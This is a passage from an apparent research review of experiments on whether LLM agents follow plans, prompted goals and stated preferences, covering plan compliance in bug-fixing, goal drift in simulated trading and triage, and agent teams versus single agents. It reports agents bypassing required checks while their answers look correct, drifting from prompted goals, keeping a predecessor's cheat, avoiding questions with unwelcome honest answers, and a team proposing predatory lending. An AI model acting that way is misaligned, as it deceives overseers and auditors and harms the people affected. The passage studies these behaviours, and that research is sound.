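A forecaster who had never seen the plan could thus have predicted most of what Devstral-small did. The forecaster could also have predicted GPT-5 mini's main departure from the plan, which was skipping reproduction, because the model tended to skip it whether or not the plan included it. The plan made more difference to the DeepSeek models, whose runs became shorter and simpler without it.

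All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and large for DeepSeek-R1. But each model also fixed between 11 and 34 bugs only when it had no plan. Liu and colleagues checked these cases by hand and found that, under the standard plan, the agent had written a faulty reproduction test and then kept changing its patch, trying in vain to pass it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. They add that the agent might have managed this because the solution was in its training data.

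Some of these differences are noise. When Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times, each model fixed between 19% and 42% of the bugs in some runs but not in others. If we count only the bugs that had the same outcome in all three runs, the number that each model fixed only without the plan falls to between 4 and 16. Average plan compliance was nearly the same on these bugs as on the full set.

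### Removing, moving and repeating phases

When Liu and colleagues removed the step of reproducing the bug from the plan, the DeepSeek models almost never did it. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often wrote reproduction tests anyway, but less consistently than when they had no plan, so the shortened plan did influence them. Both models fixed notably fewer bugs as a result. An agent may treat a step's absence from the plan as a hint to skip it.

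Removing the validation phase hurt GPT-5 mini's performance badly, because the model relies on that phase to catch and correct bad patches. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 shouldn't count for much in that conclusion. The model often produced malformed tool calls, writing its commands as ordinary text that SWE-agent couldn't execute. This happened in 349 instances when reproduction was removed from the plan, and in 413 when the plan merely asked for a summary of changes at the end. If each instance is one of the 497 bugs, that is 70% and 83% of them. SWE-agent ends a run after repeated errors of this kind, and the run then gets a low compliance score because the later phases never happen. The low score reflects a failure to operate the software and is weak evidence about whether the model would have followed the plan.

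In another version, the agents were told to patch the bug first and write the reproduction test afterward. Devstral-small still wrote the test first. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to patching, as instructed, but it had also done so without a plan, so this is weak evidence that the instruction had any effect.

The order scores can't show whether Devstral-small followed the new order or kept to the old one. Its order compliance was 0.75 on the bugs it fixed, which is what an agent would get for keeping to the old order. But the labeling program counts any new test written after the first edit as validation. If it used the same rule here, an agent that followed the new order perfectly would appear to have skipped reproduction and would also score 0.75. Devstral-small's phase compliance of 0.99 is better evidence that it kept to the old order, because under that rule a reproduction phase is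 recorded only if the test came before the patch.

Liu and colleagues interpret this as agents overriding a poorly ordered plan in favor of an order that works better. Devstral-small's behavior fits that interpretation and a fixed habit equally well. Its success rate also fell moderately under the reordered plan, even though it kept to its usual order.

There is some evidence that agents will reorder their steps to follow a plan. One version of the plan included running the project's existing tests at the start and again at the end. With this plan, GPT-5 mini, which had often run such tests unprompted, consistently ran them first, while Devstral-small ran them only after looking through the code.

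Finally, to test whether a plan loses influence as the context fills up, Liu and colleagues inserted the standard plan again every five steps. All four models fixed more bugs, but compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others. If plans lose influence over time, long runs should benefit most from reminders. Devstral-small had the longest runs but already completed nearly every phase, so it had little room to improve. GPT-5 mini had more room to improve and longer runs than DeepSeek-V3, yet its compliance barely changed. A plan's loss of influence may still explain some of the increase in bugs fixed, for example if reminders stop an agent from wandering into unrelated directories, which the phase scores would not detect.

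### Harder problems

GPT-5 mini followed the plan more closely on harder bugs. On easy ones, where the bug report often contained enough information to locate the fault, it tended to patch the code right after reading it. On difficult ones, it more often wrote a reproduction test first. This is roughly what a good programmer would do. This pattern may explain why it followed the plan slightly more closely in unsuccessful runs than in successful ones, although that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.285). Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan more closely in successful runs, and the difference was statistically significant.

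However, compliance was 13% lower on average across the models and plans on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark designed to overlap less with training data. The DeepSeek models in particular often kept reading and patching without reaching validation.

The comparison is limited to 31 bugs, selected because at least one model had fixed them under the standard plan. It also varies familiarity and difficulty together, so either could explain lower compliance. Agents that had learned their routine from familiar bugs would comply less on unfamiliar ones, but an agent stuck on a hard patch would also fail to reach validation, even if it was trying to follow the plan.

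### Plans that agents write themselves

Oota and colleagues studied declared plans with three more recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They used SWE-bench Verified, the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, and two benchmarks of website tasks, Mind2Web and WebArena. For runs with advisory plans, the table gives the share that carried out every scorable step in the declared order, averaged over three repetitions.

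| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three of the benchmarks. This excludes WebArena, where the figures are higher, but Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench also falls outside the range. Oota and colleagues attribute the WebArena results to short plans, which they say average 3.3 to 3.8 steps. However, their results table lists averages of 5.1 to 6.7, about as long as plans on the other benchmarks, so plan length doesn't obviously explain the difference. The verifier's matching rules for WebArena may be easier to satisfy.

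The model had allowed for some of the departures in advance. It could label its plan "predefined" (the steps were fixed), "sequential" (it might revise later steps after seeing the results of earlier ones), "hierarchical" (with subgoals) or "search" (with competing alternatives). The verifier checks all four types against the original list of steps. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 labeled at least 107 of its 134 plans sequential in every repetition, so a changed step there usually doesn't contradict what the model had declared.

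The labels also poorly predict which plans a model will keep. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 kept 57% of its sequential plans but only 29% of the predefined ones, which it was not supposed to change. Qwen3.6 kept 51% and 26%, respectively. On SWE-bench, both models kept predefined plans somewhat more often than sequential ones.

Oota and colleagues also tested whether a model's choice of plan type was related to the task. They shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, keeping the frequency of each type the same, and calculated how often the shuffled choices would have succeeded. The original choices did not do reliably better than the shuffled ones. A model's choice seems to reflect its general preference for certain types of plan more than the specific task.

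### Why long plans rarely survive whole

Agents kept longer plans intact much less often. Some decline is to be expected even if agents are no more careless with long plans. If they keep each step independently with probability 0.77, for example, they keep a whole plan of $n$ steps with probability $0.77^n$. This calculation, which is not from Oota and colleagues, represents each of their groups of plans by its midpoint length, or by 12 steps for the group with more than ten.

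| Declared steps | Assumed length | $0.77^n$ | Qwen3.6 on Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 4.5 | 31% | 31.5% |
| 6–7 | 6.5 | 18% | 17.9% |
| 8–10 | 9 | 10% | 8.6% |
| More than 10 | 12 | 4% | 4.2% |

Because the value of 0.77 was chosen to fit these figures, the close match shows only that a constant chance per step could produce them. Still, the low figures look less bad when considered per step. Even if agents follow only one nine-step plan in ten completely, a reader of the plan might predict each individual step correctly more than three times out of four. The verifier's scores don't show whether that is better than guessing without the plan.

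A constant chance of following each step doesn't fit every case. On ALFWorld, Gemma-4 followed 49.6% of plans with four or five steps but only 4.8% of those with six or seven, compared with the roughly 36% extrapolated from the shorter plans. Harder tasks probably have longer plans, and agents had only 24 actions to finish, so a few detours could leave a long plan incomplete.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes an effect it calls self-conditioning, in which earlier errors remain in the model's context and make later errors more likely. Based on a manual review of failed runs, the paper estimates that about 48% of those on ALFWorld showed something similar, but it warns that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

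An agent can fall short of a plan without abandoning it. In one run that Oota and colleagues print, the task was to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can. The agent looked in the fridge, took a tomato from the countertop and went to the microwave, and each of these steps matched some part of its plan. It then spent fifteen actions opening, closing, using and examining the microwave, and the printed run ends before the agent reaches the garbage can.

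### Letting a program enforce the plan

Oota and colleagues also ran an enforced version of each type of plan, in which a program controls the order of the work. With DeepSeek-V4, the success rate on ALFWorld rose from 0.48 under an advisory plan to 0.92 under an enforced one, and on SWE-bench Verified it rose from 0.36 to 0.44. These figures use the enforced type that worked best on each benchmark, which could be identified only after all four had run.

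| Condition (DeepSeek-V4) | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Advisory plan | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Enforced predefined plan | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Enforced, type chosen by the model | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Enforced, best type | 0.92 (search) | 0.44 (hierarchical) |

Search, the best-performing method on ALFWorld, generates roughly three plans for each task, tries each from a fresh start, and has a model pick the best run. The extra attempts explain some of the gain, but less than half. Oota and colleagues ran the plain agent three times per task, had the same model pick the best run, and got a success rate of 0.53. The rate was still only 0.60 when they counted a task as solved if any of the three attempts worked.

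Search discards most of the plans it writes, so its success is not really evidence that sticking to a plan helps. The predefined type is a better test because the agent writes one list and the program makes it follow that list unchanged. DeepSeek-V4 gained modestly from this on ALFWorld and hardly at all on SWE-bench. On WebArena it did worse than with an advisory plan, scoring 0.37 against 0.47. Gemma-4 gained far more, going from 0.15 to 0.52 on ALFWorld. Enforcement seems to help most where the ordinary loop works badly. Consistent with this, *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports more broadly that the software around a model often limits how long a task it can complete.

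The hierarchical type is the closest of the four to a composite AI system, because an orchestrator hands subgoals to workers. On SWE-bench it had the highest success rate but almost never finished its plans. With DeepSeek-V4 it planned nearly 14 steps per task and completed about two, so its plans were a poor guide to the steps it would carry out. It finished the whole plan in 0.5% of tasks. Presumably a correct patch can pass the benchmark's tests even if the remaining steps never run.

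In a newer experiment, *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) ran 15,475 trials on business procedures written by people, such as classifying dangerous goods and handling customer complaints. In one condition, the model got the whole procedure in its prompt. In the other, a server enforced the procedure by releasing one step at a time and waiting for the model to report it done. With the server, the share of trials in which the model used at least half of the expected tools rose from 76–95% to 95–99%, depending on the model.

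The most striking failures involved a procedure for vetting business customers. When the prompt contained the whole procedure, 31% to 49% of correct answers, depending on the model, came from runs that had bypassed it. Someone who saw only the answers would have had no reason to suspect this. Releasing the steps one at a time reduced the share to between 0% and 8%.

Using at least half of the expected tools is a lenient standard, though. When Schabert and Peters raised the standard to every expected tool, step-by-step release lowered adherence from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. The server relies on the model to report when a step is complete, so a model could presumably still skip a tool within a step. The comparison also somewhat favors the server, because the researchers had already used its records to correct faults in the procedures.

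Better-written instructions didn't stop agents from bypassing procedures either. Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures with explicit requirements, tool names and decision thresholds, which raised DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy from 61% to 83%. But the share of its correct answers from runs that bypassed the procedure also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%. They think the added detail let the model infer some answers without doing the checks.

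### Failure, adaptation or habit

Whether a departure from a plan counts as a failure depends partly on what the plan is for. A company that has to vet its customers needs the agent to carry out the planned checks, because a correct answer without them is no use to an auditor. A programmer who wants a bug fixed may not care whether the agent reproduced it first.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, classes 763 cases (11.5%) as departures from the expected course, such as a plan the agent had agreed with the user. Only 35 cases involved an agent failing to adapt when circumstances changed. But users have little reason to report a departure that worked out well, so these numbers don't show how often departures are harmful.

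In some cases, there is good evidence that agents depart from plans as a sensible adaptation. GPT-5 mini adjusted its procedure to how hard the bug was, and some agents did better when they skipped a reproduction test that they couldn't write correctly. The three larger models that Schabert and Peters tested lost 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points of accuracy when steps were released one at a time and they could no longer look ahead. The smallest model, Ministral 3 8B, became more accurate. Liu and colleagues advise against training agents to maximize compliance with plans.

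Trained habit best explains much of the bug-fixing behavior, judging by Liu and colleagues' comparison with runs that had no plan. A habit should persist even when the instructions change, whereas an agent that adapts should behave differently when the problem changes. By this test, Devstral-small's order of work looks like a habit. GPT-5 mini seems to combine habit and adaptation, which may be hard to separate because a model could well learn in training when to skip a step.

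There is much less evidence about declared plans. Oota and colleagues ran the same tasks without a plan, but they compare those runs by success and cost and don't report whether the agents took the same steps, so their results can't show how much an agent's own plan changes what it does.

Agents can also follow written instructions too closely. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI on projects whose instruction files no longer matched the code. Claude Code's choices agreed with the existing code only 7.5% of the time, and Codex CLI's only 0.8%. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the outdated file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised agreement with the code to 94.4% and 88.3%, respectively. The files described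 how the code should look, not a sequence of steps, so the result doesn't contradict the findings on plans, but it does make it hard to argue that agents generally ignore written instructions.

None of the three experiments on plans and procedures used the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini and three older or smaller models, and two of the three models in Oota and colleagues' study have 35 billion parameters or fewer. Schabert and Peters call Kimi K2.5 a frontier model, but only among models with public weights. Stronger models might keep to long plans much more often simply by making fewer slips. If the chance of keeping each step rose from 0.77 to 0.95, the share of nine-step plans kept in full would rise from about 10% to 63%. Fewer slips would not necessarily change a model's habits, since Devstral-small completed nearly every phase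 but still did them in its usual order.

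## Experiments on whether agents keep to prompted goals and professed preferences

An agent that abandons its plan may still be pursuing its goal, so experiments on goal drift let the agent choose its method and check whether its actions still serve the prompted goal after many steps. During these experiments, the agent usually faces pressure from its environment to pursue a different goal.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, introduced a stock-trading test that later researchers have reused. A model plays a portfolio manager at an invented firm, and the system prompt gives it one goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. In each simulated quarter, it gets new money and prices and decides what to buy and sell. Some stocks serve the goal and others serve a competing goal, in this case profit. Some runs add pressure through emails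 from unhappy investors and news about more successful rivals, but these contain no direct instruction to change the goal.

The main score measures how much pressure changes the agent's behavior. Arike and colleagues take the share of available money that the agent puts into stocks that serve its goal in a baseline run without pressure, then subtract the share it puts into them under pressure. If an agent invests 90% of its money according to the goal without pressure and 60% with it, its drift is 0.3.

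When the prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most in the profit version. It's debatable whether this was a failure, since a fund manager told to maximize profit might reasonably respond to complaints from the fund's own investors. When Arike and colleagues added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore emissions completely, the drift nearly disappeared.

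In a harder version, the agent had an intermediate goal of maximizing profit until the firm managed $5 billion. It then had to notice this, switch to the goal of low emissions, and sell its high-emission stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes kept a few stocks it should have sold.

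Arike and colleagues first tested whether agents drift because the goal is too far back in the context. They replaced the first phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, and drift was much lower for nearly all models. They then replaced the agent's earlier messages with random strings, and drift rose with the number of such messages. Models seem to continue whatever pattern of behavior they find in their context. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. If they are right, a long history causes little drift unless it contains many actions that served another goal.

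### Drift inherited from another agent

An agent can also find such a history in its context because another agent produced it. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this with eight model variants in the stock-trading simulation, using 10 random seeds for each experiment. They calculate drift at step $t$ from the money in stocks that serve the goal, $B_{\text{goal}}$, and the money in stocks that oppose it, $B_{\text{opposed}}$:

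$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{opposed}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

A drift score of 0 means all the money serves the goal, and 1 means all of it opposes the goal. An agent with 80 of 100 units in stocks that serve the goal and 20 in stocks that oppose it has a drift of $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.2$. The formula doesn't subtract a baseline, so it measures adherence to the goal but doesn't show what caused a departure. It also describes the agent's holdings at one moment, so the score can return to 0 after a lapse.

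When the goal was profit and the prompt was strongly worded, seven of the eight variants showed no drift or almost none over 30 steps of pressure. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model in the set. Menon and colleagues then took the history of one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, put it into the context of each newer model, and let that model continue for 10 steps.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, mostly continued GPT-4o-mini's drift. The "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which write out reasoning before they answer, usually identified the correct goal but struggled to pursue it. Only the two GPT-5 models reliably returned to the correct goal.

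In a longer test, GPT-4o-mini spent 32 steps minimizing emissions, as its prompt required, and another 10 in which it should have pursued profit. A newer model then took over for 10 steps. The table shows which models reliably returned to the goal in the two takeover tests, and which adopted a new goal when Menon and colleagues changed the prompt partway through another test.

| Model | Takeover after pressure | Takeover after the 32-step phase | New goal in the prompt |
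|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No |

In the 32-step takeover, most of the models that failed put each quarter's new money into profitable stocks, as their goal required, but kept the low-emission stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought. If a model inherits 300 units of the wrong stocks and invests 10 new units correctly in each of 10 quarters, it ends with 100 units that serve the goal and 300 that don't, a drift of 0.75. Someone who used the prompt to predict the model's behavior would get every purchase right but the final portfolio badly wrong.

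Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift because the prompt told the agent to reallocate earlier investments too. It might also be reluctance to undo earlier decisions. In a run without a takeover, Qwen3-235B called two of its low-emission stocks prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders or signals from the system". In the takeover after pressure, GPT-5-mini had trouble returning fully to the goal when the prompt left out the sentence about existing investments, but consistently did so when the prompt included it. The sentence made little difference to most of the other models.

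Asking an agent about its goal would not have revealed this kind of drift, because the newer models often stated the goal correctly while holding a portfolio that didn't fit it. In the earlier experiments by Arike and colleagues, agents also stated their goal at the end of each run, but their answers tracked the measured drift well. GPT-4o mini named a goal at odds with its prompt in a large majority of runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

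The goal-reversal test shows that the history doesn't have to come from a weaker model. After each model had pursued profit for 15 steps, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profit. The thinking version of Claude usually switched to the new goal. In one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!", which was wrong because its mandate had been profit until the prompt changed.

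Models that follow the system prompt when a user contradicts it may still be prone to drift. Menon and colleagues gave agents a profit goal in the system prompt and then a user message asking for low emissions. Both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models usually followed the user. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, even though it was among the models most prone to inherited drift.

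Inherited drift was weaker in a second simulation, where the agent ordered patients in an emergency-room queue. Its prompted goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and the pressure consisted of patient deaths, complaints and bad press. Drift here is the share of insured-uninsured pairs in the wrong order. Two insured and two uninsured patients make four such pairs, so one pair in the wrong order gives a drift of 0.25. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after the period of pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. After a switch of goals, Gemini 2.5 Flash also failed to recover fully.

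Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Another possible reason is that an earlier agent's mistakes disappear as patients leave the queue, whereas stocks stay until someone sells them. Some of the differences may be noise, because the study used only five seeds and two models that drifted under pressure alone recovered well after a takeover. Drift also isn't always bad, since an agent that drifts in this simulation starts treating the sickest patients first.

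*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested coding agents whose system prompt set a constraint while comments in the code pushed them to break it. The agents broke the constraint much more readily in some conflicts than in others. One likely factor was how well the constraint fitted the model's trained values. A prompted goal therefore predicts behavior better when it agrees with those values.

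### Takeovers in real work

Agents in a composite AI system often continue work that another agent began. In the server example, a new sub-agent might find forty-one services that keep logs for a week and treat that as the company's standard. It would pick up the pattern from the settings, without seeing the earlier agent's messages.

*The Handoff Tax* (2026) separates these two kinds of inheritance in coding agents, which take over both a history and a set of files. Stronger models that took over from weaker ones did better with less of the weaker model's history, while weaker models that took over from stronger ones did worse without the history. An orchestrator that starts each sub-agent with a fresh context may therefore prevent some inherited drift, but the sub-agent may also lose useful information, and it still inherits the files.

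The same problem appears with newer models. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tests models that take over after a weaker model has done something wrong, such as cheating on a coding test or writing a false record. The new model has to check the work, repair it and tell the team. Frontier models passed 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. Often the new model identified the cheat as wrong but kept it, much like the agents that knew their goal but kept the old stocks. Showing the new model exactly what its predecessor had changed had mixed effects.

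### What models say they prefer

Models also express preferences that no prompt has given them, such as valuing honesty over politeness. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. Several teams have applied this distinction to language models, but they count quite different things as choices.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions and several concrete scenarios for each. They estimated how often a model favors a principle $A$ from ten paraphrases of the general question, then compared this with how often it favors $A$ in the scenarios:

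$$D = |\Pr(A \mid \text{context}) - \Pr(A)|$$

The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that endorsed a principle in all ten paraphrases but followed it in only 63% of the scenarios would have a deviation of 0.37. Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because about 84% of its answers to the general questions were neutral.

Some of this deviation comes from mismatches between the general questions and the scenarios. GPT-4.1 said that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it chose to swerve a car into one person to save five. It refused to swerve into two people, which Gu and colleagues count as a deviation, although the general question asked only about sacrificing one. Another general question asks whether people care more about looks than money in a partner, but its scenarios have the model choose a partner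 while playing Peter or Kate. The model's belief about how people choose needn't match the choice it makes as one imagined person.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) make the more basic objection that the model never controls a car, so its "revealed" preference is an answer to another hypothetical question. The numbers are a useful measure of how consistently a model answers general and specific questions, but they don't measure whether its answers predict its actions.

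### How the question changes the gap

The measured gap also depends heavily on which answers a model is allowed to give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied 24 models and 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness. They asked each model which value in every pair should take priority, and ranked the values by its answers. They made a second ranking from the model's choices in 3,000 written dilemmas and compared the two using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

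When models had to pick a side in both the general questions and the dilemmas, the correlation varied widely between models. It was much higher when models could answer "equal" or "it depends" to the general questions and Mahajan and colleagues left those answers out of the ranking. For Llama 3.1 405B, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because so few firm choices remained.

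The same model can therefore seem to follow its stated values closely or hardly at all, depending on the form of the questions. The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 is the most useful result for predicting its choices. Preferences that a model states when it could have said "it depends" seem to be much better evidence of what it will choose than those it states only because it has to pick. The dilemmas are hypothetical, though, and a forced choice may be a poor guide to what an agent does when it can ask for help or do nothing.

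Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values into its system prompt and told the model to follow it strictly. The prompt didn't reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it consistently moved Claude models' choices further away. They cite earlier experiments in which similar prompts improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. A single goal like "maximize profits" is easier to follow, which may be one reason the newer models did so well in the stock-trading test before any takeover.

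### Predicting choices from earlier choices

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared a model's explanations with a formula fitted to its past choices. In one theme, the model picks the better of two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, then names the attribute that mattered most. Two other themes use the same structure for public policies and software. For each model and theme, Freedman and Toni fitted

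$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

where $p$ is the probability of choosing option A, $d_f$ is A's advantage on attribute $f$ in levels, and $\beta_f$ is the weight that the model's past choices imply for that attribute.

Suppose the weights are 1.2 for efficacy and 0.9 for safety, with $\beta_0 = 0$. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is two levels better on safety, and they are equal on everything else. Efficacy then adds 1.2 in A's favor and safety adds 1.8 in B's favor, so the formula predicts a choice of B, with safety as the main driver.

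Across four model families, each with and without extended reasoning, the formula correctly predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. A rule that weighted all attributes equally was 11% less accurate, so the models' past choices contained information about their priorities. But the attribute a model named matched the formula's main driver only 61.0% of the time. Picking one of the four attributes at random would match 25% of the time, though a model could do better than that just by naming an attribute on which its chosen option was ahead.

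Many of the mismatches occurred when two attributes mattered almost equally. The model and the formula disagreed in 42% of those cases, compared with 11% when one attribute clearly dominated. To find out which was right when they disagreed, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute and asked the model to choose again. Removing the attribute the formula had identified as the driver changed the choice in 59.2% of 314 cases, and removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%. In these cases, the record of past choices was a better guide to what drove the model's choice than its own explanation. However, all the options were invented, and no patient received a drug.

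### Making models perform the task they choose

Wang and colleagues tried to make the choice real by having 20 models pick one of two tasks and then carry it out. In one experiment, the models chose between a short and a long version of the same job, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures. In another, they chose which of two questions to answer. In a third, they chose between professional tasks from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark and began the work. Wang and colleagues cut off the GDPval answers after 300 tokens to save money, but the models didn't know this when they chose.

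Models chose the short version more often for tedious tasks like sorting words than for creative ones like writing metaphors, even when the amount of text was the same. More capable models showed this tendency more strongly. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, so a model would choose a similar question without this problem about 86% of the time.

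Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. It seems to conflict with the honesty and helpfulness that developers train models for, but the experiment doesn't show that a model would answer such a question dishonestly if it had no alternative, as is usually the case in ordinary use.

More capable models also had more consistent preferences. They were less likely to choose A over B, B over C, and then C over A. This pattern was clearest for the questions ($r = -0.67$ between capability and the frequency of such cycles). For the professional tasks, the relationship was weak and not statistically significant once Wang and colleagues excluded models that tended to pick an option because of its position.

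Because the models have to do the task, this experiment gives stronger evidence about behavior than answers to dilemmas do. It's less clear that the work is a burden to a model the way paying money is to a person. Wang and colleagues could have tested whether the requirement matters by dropping it in half the trials. They also didn't ask the same models separately what they prefer, so the experiment can't measure a gap between stated preferences and behavior. Gu, Mahajan and Freedman and their colleagues collected stated preferences but compared them only with hypothetical choices. A better test would be to ask a model which tasks it prefers and later, in a fresh context, let it choose among those tasks and do the work.

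### From one agent to a composite system

The drift experiments give fairly good evidence that a recent model with one clear goal in its own prompt will keep to that goal for a few dozen steps if it starts the work itself. A sub-agent with a short, explicit objective is in a similar situation, but it can keep to that objective without serving the system's goal, as with the log cuts in the server example.

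*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore defines goal drift in a multi-agent system more broadly, as an agent putting its role ahead of the overall task. A common case is a verifier that rejects results that already meet the goal, because its role is to accept only answers beyond doubt. The stock-trading score would not detect this, since it compares an agent only with the goal in its own prompt.

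The message an agent receives may also differ from what the sender meant. In simulated company workflows, *EAIR* (2026) found that 137 of 146 first summaries omitted a manager's expression of uncertainty, while the scope of the request changed in at most 3.3% of cases. An agent that faithfully follows such a summary may act with more confidence than the manager had.

A model's preferences could matter more in a team than in a single agent. If agents pick work from a shared list, they may leave the tedious items until last, and copies of one model would all share the same preferences. Mixing models might not help much, because Wang and colleagues found that different models ranked types of question similarly (median correlation about 0.79), though less so for professional tasks. However, they tested each model alone, and sub-agents would have little choice if an orchestrator assigned every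 task.

The drift experiments are also short and simple compared with the work that agents now do. In Menon and colleagues' takeover tests, the longest stock-trading history covered 52 quarters, the last 10 of them under the new model, and every stock served one goal or the other. The engineer who wants a lower bill without harm to service has given the system two aims that can conflict. To calculate a drift score for that system, someone would first have to decide how much outage risk a given saving is worth.

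## Experiments comparing teams of agents with single agents

The goal-drift experiments mostly tested one agent at a time, with a goal that a program could score. To see what changes when several agents share the work, researchers need to give the same task to a team and to a single agent running the same model. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 tasks in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They scored success at the business objective separately from adherence to the behavior specification. Most of them work at Anthropic, and their main experiments use its Claude models.

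### A consultancy and a software team

The consultancy answers a client's request with a proposal. Its agents play managers, specialists and interns, such as a research director, a cost analyst and an intern who searches the web. They work in rounds and email the agents on their contact lists. A communication director writes the proposal from what the others send.

Shen and colleagues wrote ten client requests, basing each on a large enforcement action by a different US federal agency. In one, a bank wants to raise its profits from consumer lending by 25% within 18 months. It notes that its most profitable borrowers often come from lower-income households and minority communities, because they refinance, extend their loans and pay late fees. It also wants a strategy it can defend against claims of predatory lending. This request is based on the case against Countrywide Financial, which paid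 $335 million to settle allegations of discriminatory lending.

In the software team, project managers split the work into tickets, and coders complete the tickets and ask other coders to approve the results. One of the team's two tasks was to build a system that picks 50 news articles from a collection that includes fake news. The researchers had given the fake articles higher view counts on average. The other task was to write a policy for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

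Seven language models scored each proposal from 1 to 7 on business and on ethics. The business criteria, such as innovation and cost savings, come from consulting competitions. The ethics criteria come from an earlier version of Claude's constitution and include privacy and freedom from discrimination. Shen and colleagues scored the software without graders by running it on new data and measuring views and fake articles, or costs and missed cases of sepsis. They then rescaled all scores to a range of 0 to 1.

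In the consultancy tasks, the single agent got a list of the team's roles and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing its proposal. In the software tasks, it got extra iterations because it had to do all the work itself. Shen and colleagues ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times.

Some of the trade-off between business and ethics comes from how proposals are graded. A refusal gets the top ethics score, although a behavior specification also calls for a model to be useful. The business graders were told to check whether a proposal had replaced the client's problem with an easier or more ethical one. A cautious answer can therefore lose business points for the same reason that it gains ethics points.

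### The gap for Claude Opus 4.1

On average, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single Claude Opus 4.1 agents. In the consultancy, teams scored 2.92 points lower on ethics, on the 1–7 scale.

Single agents more often refused or proposed something quite different from what the client wanted than teams did. One told the bank that it would not help target vulnerable people and suggested financial education and transparent fees instead. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team proposed looking for customers in zip codes with household incomes below $45,000, selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and writing a business justification for regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

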